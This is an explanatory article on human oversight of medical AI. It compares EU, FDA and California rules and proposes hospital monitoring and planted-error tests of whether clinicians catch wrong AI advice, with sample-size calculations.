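Hospitals don't have to meet these oversight duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until the duties apply, clinicians and patients depend on existing device law, which doesn't specifically require human oversight.

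The rules may also change before they take effect. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because device law already protects people equally well. Limiting the human oversight requirements would be hard to justify under today's device law, but that law is being revised. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

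Organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but since July 2026 the law has made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review advice helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Congress passed a law in 2016 that exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains the four criteria:

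1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

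The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. For example, a doctor who learns that a dose recommendation was made without a recent kidney test knows what to check.

But clinicians who can review a recommendation may not do so, or may miss the error. The FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests, but does not ask them to report how often clinicians correct the software's errors. In one of its examples, software for kidney failure meets the criterion partly because the clinician is "expected to have sufficient time and training".

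When a decision is urgent, the FDA still treats the software as a device, reasoning that clinicians will probably not have time to review the basis for the advice and that automation bias increases under time pressure. It does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from ordinary medical information, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event within 24 hours. The sepsis alert in Nevada would presumably count as urgent too. A doctor with 150 messages to answer may be just as short of time, although no single message is urgent.

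Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA relaxed its position in 2026. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the agency dropped its discussion of automation bias and urgency from one part of the guidance, which would leave more software unregulated. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA moved the limit on urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth, so its approach to them has not changed. The January text supports Covington, and automation bias also appears under the fourth criterion. Covington adds that the FDA has still not defined which decisions are time-critical.

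The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements when software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other criteria. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, lists of options misled radiologists more often than single answers did, even though a single answer sounds riskier.

### A state law on who decides

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, regulates the reviewer more directly, but it applies to health insurers, not to doctors who receive treatment advice from AI. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not software, may deny, delay or change care on the grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

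An insurer whose reviewers spent 1.2 seconds per claim, as reported at Cigna, would struggle to meet that duty. But the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to measure how often their reviewers correct the software.

| Condition | EU AI Act, from August 2028 | FDA guidance | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge to judge | Required of developers and hospitals | Developers should supply the information | Reviewer must be competent |
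| Mental room | "Necessary support", with no mention of time | Considered for urgent decisions, otherwise assumed | Assumed |
| Authority to decide | Required | Assumed | Required |
| Interventions that take effect | Override and stop functions required | Assumed | Software cannot issue the denial itself |

All three largely leave it to employers to organize clinicians' working day. The FDA's guidance is not binding, although the four criteria come from the statute.

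### What a hospital can see across thousands of cases

According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), University of Michigan law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians. Clinicians cannot detect some failures from their own patients alone, which supports his argument.

Suppose that 50 clinicians each review 200 AI outputs a month and, as in the earlier examples, correct 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct outputs. The AI's error rate then doubles from 2% to 4%. Each clinician's overrides rise from about 11 a month to about 13, which nobody would notice. The hospital's total rises by 70, from 570 to 640, while chance alone would usually move it by less than 50.

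Even the hospital can miss the change if it counts only overrides. If the clinicians have also become complacent and now correct only 20% of errors, the total falls to 560 overrides even though the AI makes twice as many errors. To avoid this, the hospital has to compare a random sample of outputs with the right answers. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 errors before the change and 40 after it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

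A medical AI tool's performance can change after a hospital starts using it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of a risk model used nationwide by the US Veterans Health Administration, in which false positives increased over time. They also cite an analysis that found that 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates, so a doctor's experience with a tool may come from an older version. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model can start to behave differently even without an update, because the patients, the equipment or the way staff code diagnoses has changed.

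A hospital can also look for patterns in the errors. One endocrinologist might see three false cancer flags in a month and not consider that unusual, but the hospital might find that most of its false flags come from one new ultrasound machine. It can compare error rates between groups of patients too, including groups that any one doctor rarely sees.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* also describes silent deployment, in which the software runs but staff do not see its output. The hospital can then compare the AI's answers with what happened to the patients, and measure its clinicians' unaided performance on the same cases. This is a good way to test software before a launch or a major update, but it can't show how clinicians will respond to the AI's advice.

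Patients could also report errors, like the one in London. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients should be able to question an AI-mediated recommendation and ask for human review or another assessment. Those requests would give the hospital more cases to investigate, mostly involving mistakes a layperson can recognise.

The AI Act will require hospitals to monitor a system according to the developer's instructions, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months will not be able to compare one winter's errors with the previous winter's.

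### Testing reviewers with planted errors

None of the three rules explicitly requires a hospital to find out whether its own clinicians catch wrong advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend testing this before a tool is put into use and again after workflow changes, with limits and responses decided beforehand. They leave the numerical limits to each hospital.

A hospital could build such a test from old cases whose right answers it knows. Clinicians would review them in a training copy of the software, so that no wrong advice could reach a real patient's record. Most of the advice would be correct. The wrong advice should come mainly from mistakes the tool has made, because errors planted on easy cases would make the results misleading. The hospital would then calculate both the correction rate and the false override rate, because a clinician could pass a test of the correction rate alone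 by rejecting all the advice.

It should set the pass mark from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose that the tool errs in 5% of cases and the hospital will tolerate at most 20 uncaught errors per 1,000. Then

$$0.05 \times (1-d) \leq 0.02,$$

so the correction rate $d$ must be at least 60%. The hospital also needs a ceiling on false overrides. At 5%, they would add about 48 errors per 1,000 cases, which is acceptable only if a needless override does much less harm than a missed error. For a dangerous drug, the hospital might demand a far higher correction rate.

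If clinicians score below the pass mark, the hospital should do more than tell them to be more careful. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest responses such as redesigning the workflow, adjusting alerts, and restricting the tool until staff pass another test. A hospital could also have a pharmacist check every dose, or withdraw the tool. It should decide in advance how it will respond, because a hospital that has already paid for the software and reorganised its clinics around it will be tempted to lower the pass mark.

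The setting of a test matters as much as its cases. A test in a quiet room measures only whether clinicians can find errors when they have time, which is one of the four conditions. A test during an ordinary shift is more realistic but takes attention away from real patients. A reasonable compromise would be to add a few simulated cases to each clinician's week, with the usual time limits. Staff would know about the programme, and the software would have to keep these cases separate from real ones. Clinicians might still check the simulated cases more carefully, so the results would probably somewhat overstate how well they catch errors.

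### How many errors a test needs

To estimate a correction rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points either way, a hospital needs about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.1^2} \approx 92$$

wrong recommendations. If the AI errs 2% of the time, an audit of real cases would have to cover about 4,600 to find that many. Planting the errors is much quicker. If one test case in ten contains wrong advice, 920 cases are enough, or 20 each for 46 clinicians. At two minutes a case, that comes to about 31 hours of staff time in total.

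Each clinician would see only two errors, so the test measures the group rather than individuals. Even with ten errors, a doctor who caught six could have a true correction rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The calculation also treats every answer as independent, but if 46 doctors all see the same two errors, the hospital learns a lot about those two errors and very little about others.

The hospital could be confident that the true rate is above 60% if clinicians caught 65 of the 92 errors (71%), but not if they caught 57 (62%).

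Tests for rare, lethal errors must be even larger. If clinicians catch all 30 fatal doses in a test, they could still be missing almost 10% of such doses in practice. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%, they would have to catch all of about 300 fatal doses. For errors this dangerous, a hard dose limit in the prescribing software may be more practical than proving that clinicians almost never miss them. Tests also can't replace monitoring of real cases, because they can include only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

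### Whether any of this reduces harm

The main objection to such programmes is that they take time and money from patient care, with little evidence yet that they prevent injuries. Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge this, citing a 2026 review that identified 77 governance frameworks for AI in healthcare organisations and found that many had limited real-world applicability. They describe their own proposals as safeguards to test, not as a proven standard.

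The objection is stronger against some measures than others. A committee that meets every month to approve documents may cost a great deal and never find an error. A planted-error test at least measures something the hospital would otherwise have to assume, and 31 hours is little time for a large hospital. But the result protects nobody unless the hospital acts on it, and even then the response may not work.

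It would be hard to prove that testing reduces injuries, since even the Kenyan trial was too small to detect a modest difference in treatment failures. A group of hospitals could instead introduce testing ward by ward in random order and count the serious AI errors that reach signed notes and prescriptions. These errors are far more common than injuries, so a study of realistic size could show whether testing reduces them.
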